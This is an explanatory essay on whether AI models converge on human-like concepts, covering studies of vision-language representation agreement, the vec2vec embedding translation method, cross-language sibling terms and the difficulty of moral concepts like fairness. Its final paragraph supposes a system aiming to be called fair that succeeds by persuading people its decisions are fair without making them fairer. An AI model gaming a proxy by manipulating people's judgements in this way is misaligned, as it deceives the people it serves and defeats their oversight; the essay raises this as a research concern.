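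Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, a car may have the same neighbour in two models because there are few other cars. In a larger collection, its neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in the language model.

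When Koepke and colleagues increased the collection to 15 million items, the agreement between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, but pairs of models that used the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 at the larger sizes the researchers tested. Agreement between pictures and text remained stable only when the neighbourhood grew with the collection, staying at 1% of the items. The ten neighbours in the original test were also about 1% of the 1,024 items, so Gröger and colleagues' result may describe the same coarse agreement.

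Missing details in the captions only partly explain why vision and language models disagree. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write longer captions for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into named classes. Agreement between the vision and language models stopped improving once the captions reached 100 to 250 words. When they averaged the photographs in each class and compared the distances between classes, the vision and language models had a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The gap was larger when they compared the distances between all individual photographs.

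This resembles the results for human categories, where models matched people better on broad groups than on the order within them. The results from pictures are therefore some evidence that different data lead to the same broad categories, but much weaker evidence that they lead to the same detailed concepts.

Researchers also disagree about what causes the convergence. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests a more modest reading of Huh and colleagues, in which models converge on the structure that generated their observations. For models trained on the internet, that structure includes human habits, because people choose what to photograph as well as what to write. *An Ontology of Representations* centres its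 criticism on this, arguing that current systems converge on the statistics of the world at a human scale, filtered through human instruments and theories.

Similar architecture may also contribute. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights were more alike (CKA of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612). An untrained model has no concepts of the world, so a high CKA doesn't require them. But size can inflate CKA, so the exact comparison is less reliable.

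Convergence among models does not show that they converge with people. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explicitly states the extra assumption that brains share the ideal representation. If they do, and if models approach that representation, larger and better models should resemble brains more closely.

### Translating between models without a dictionary

If two models have the same geometry, it should be possible to match their vectors without knowing which ones represent the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a system called vec2vec that does this for models that turn whole passages into vectors. They gave it a million vectors from each of two models, but the two sets came from different passages, so no passage was represented in both.

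Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec to meet several requirements at once. Its translated vectors had to pass as real to a second network trained to tell the two apart. A vector translated into the other model's space and back had to return close to where it started. The translation also had to preserve how similar passages were to one another. When Jha and colleagues removed these requirements in tests on one pair of models, the method stopped working.

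Across twenty combinations of source and target model, the full system placed the correct passage's vector closest among 8,192 candidates 82% to 100% of the time. This is strong evidence that these text models share much more than a few broad groups.

Vec2vec did worse on text that differed from its training data, which consisted of search questions and Wikipedia answers. When Jha and colleagues tested it on medical records, its accuracy was 60% or less in eighteen of the twenty combinations. With CLIP, which learned from pictures as well as captions, accuracy ranged from about 0% to 72%.

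Vec2vec does little to answer the objection about human text, because it translates between models that learned from human text. Even CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, and the test used its text vectors. Koepke and colleagues also count this work among results from restricted settings that don't carry over to large, varied collections of pictures and text. Jha and colleagues' own conjecture covers only models with the same training objective and kind of data, so it doesn't imply that a mind with different senses would have the same geometry.

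### What if a system has never met snow?

Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis accept that concepts depend on experience. People who have never seen snow may have no concept of it, but they would soon recognise it as a distinct kind of thing if they moved somewhere snowy. An AI system could likewise lack a concept because it rarely comes up in the training data.

This is a reasonable explanation for some failures on rare words, and researchers can test it by checking whether more data helps. Adding web text improved results on the Hindi analogies, for example. Doshi and colleagues also cite evidence that the similarity between translated sentences is weaker for languages with little training text.

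The explanation works less well for *brother*. Hungarian and English speakers both grow up with older and younger brothers, so a difference in experience can't easily explain why their words differ. A supporter could reply that "brother" and "elder brother" are both natural concepts, and that each language names only some of them. In this weaker version of the hypothesis, there is a limited set of natural concepts instead of a single one.

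The weaker version still makes predictions if the set is small enough. Age and sex give four kinds of sibling, which can be grouped in fifteen ways. English sorts them into two groups and Hungarian into four. None of the words that Khalilia and colleagues list for English, Hungarian, Japanese, Indonesian and Javanese covers elder brothers and younger sisters but no other siblings. That fits the hypothesis, and finding that such words are common would count against it. But if a supporter would call any of the fifteen groupings natural, the hypothesis would predict nothing about siblings.

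AI systems raise the same difficulty, because a supporter can respond to any failure by suggesting that the system lacked the right data. Researchers therefore need to decide in advance how much data should be enough. Suppose a model trained on a great deal of text about a concept could make good predictions with it, but drew the concept's boundaries where no human culture does. That would be evidence against the hypothesis.

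Humans and AI systems can also differ in how they learn, as well as in their experience. A comment on *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* points out that the learning algorithm has its own tendencies. Deep networks seem to have a weaker tendency than human vision to treat almost identical inputs alike, so tiny changes to an input can fool them.

The LessWrong post *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes a less ambitious view that takes such differences into account. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs have very different ancestors but evolved similar bodies because they faced similar pressures. Minds may likewise form similar concepts when they learn in similar environments under similar pressures, and different concepts when the environments or pressures change. This view fits the evidence better, since models and people agree most about common things that people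 often write about and photograph. It is also less reassuring, because it gives little reason to expect human concepts from a future system that learns in a very different way.

### Are moral concepts like capitals and plurals?

People who want an AI system to treat others fairly are relying on its concept of fairness. *Fair* is a common word, so a shortage of text is unlikely to be the main problem. But moral concepts lack most of the features that make capitals and plurals easy to test. Anyone can look up the capital of France or the plural of *mouse*. People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a tax is fair, so an answer key would mostly record its writer's opinions.

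Pictures don't help much either. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as an example of a sentence that is easy to write but hard to show in an image. The best reply to the objection about human text is therefore least useful for concepts like freedom of speech.

A comment on *Wittgenstein's Language Games*, another LessWrong post, suggests that the hypothesis fails completely for morality. The commenter expects that infinitely many moralities are valid, which would rule out even a limited set of natural ones. This is an expectation rather than a finding. Moral disagreement alone doesn't establish it, because two people who argue about whether a tax is fair must share enough of a concept of fairness to be arguing about the same thing.

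Wentworth's claim also covers only the inputs to human values, meaning the things people care about, and not how much they care about each one. Someone who thinks that lying is always wrong and someone who accepts white lies can have the same concept of a lie. *Lie*, *promise* and *pain* could all be natural concepts even if nothing in the world determines how to weigh them against each other.

Agreement with people on clear cases may not show that a model has learned the concept someone wants to use as a goal. Suppose a direction in a model's vectors ranks a hundred everyday decisions by fairness exactly as people do. It might represent how fair a decision is, or how likely people are to call it fair. Both would rank everyday decisions in nearly the same order, so the test couldn't distinguish them. But a system whose goal was to be called fair could succeed by persuading people that its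 decisions were fair, without making them fairer.
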